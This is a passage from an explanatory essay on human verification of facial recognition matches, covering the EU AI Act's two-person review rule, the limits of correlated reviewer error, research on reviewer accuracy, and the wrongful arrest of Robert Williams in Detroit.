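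The EU AI Act takes the second approach. Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't require reasons for the match or an account of the system's internals. This duty is in Chapter III, so it doesn't start until December 2027. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

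Having two people compare the same pair of photos provides less protection than it seems. Suppose face recognition software matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million driving licence photos will then produce about ten wrong matches, all of people who look a lot like the suspect. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of these lookalikes, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4% of them, or 0.4 people on average. But the same resemblance is likely to mislead both reviewers. If they always made the same mistakes, they would confirm two innocent people on average, as many as one reviewer would alone.

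David White and colleagues found in 2015 that people choosing from a list of faces returned by facial recognition software were wrong more than half the time. Passport staff who used the software every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. So the Act's requirement that reviewers be competent and trained may matter more than the number of reviewers.

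The arrest of Robert Williams shows what can happen when the person confirming a face match relies on the same evidence as the software. Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop, and their software matched a frame from the security video to Williams's old driving licence photo. They then showed a set of photos, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or solely on a witness picking them from a line-up that followed directly from one.

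Robbins's distinction between decisions and machines applies here. Nobody has to explain why the software found two faces similar, but the police do have to justify arresting Williams, and for that they need evidence that doesn't depend on how he looks. An officer could have found such evidence in his favor by asking him where he had been. Around the time of the theft, he had posted a video from his car on his way home from work.
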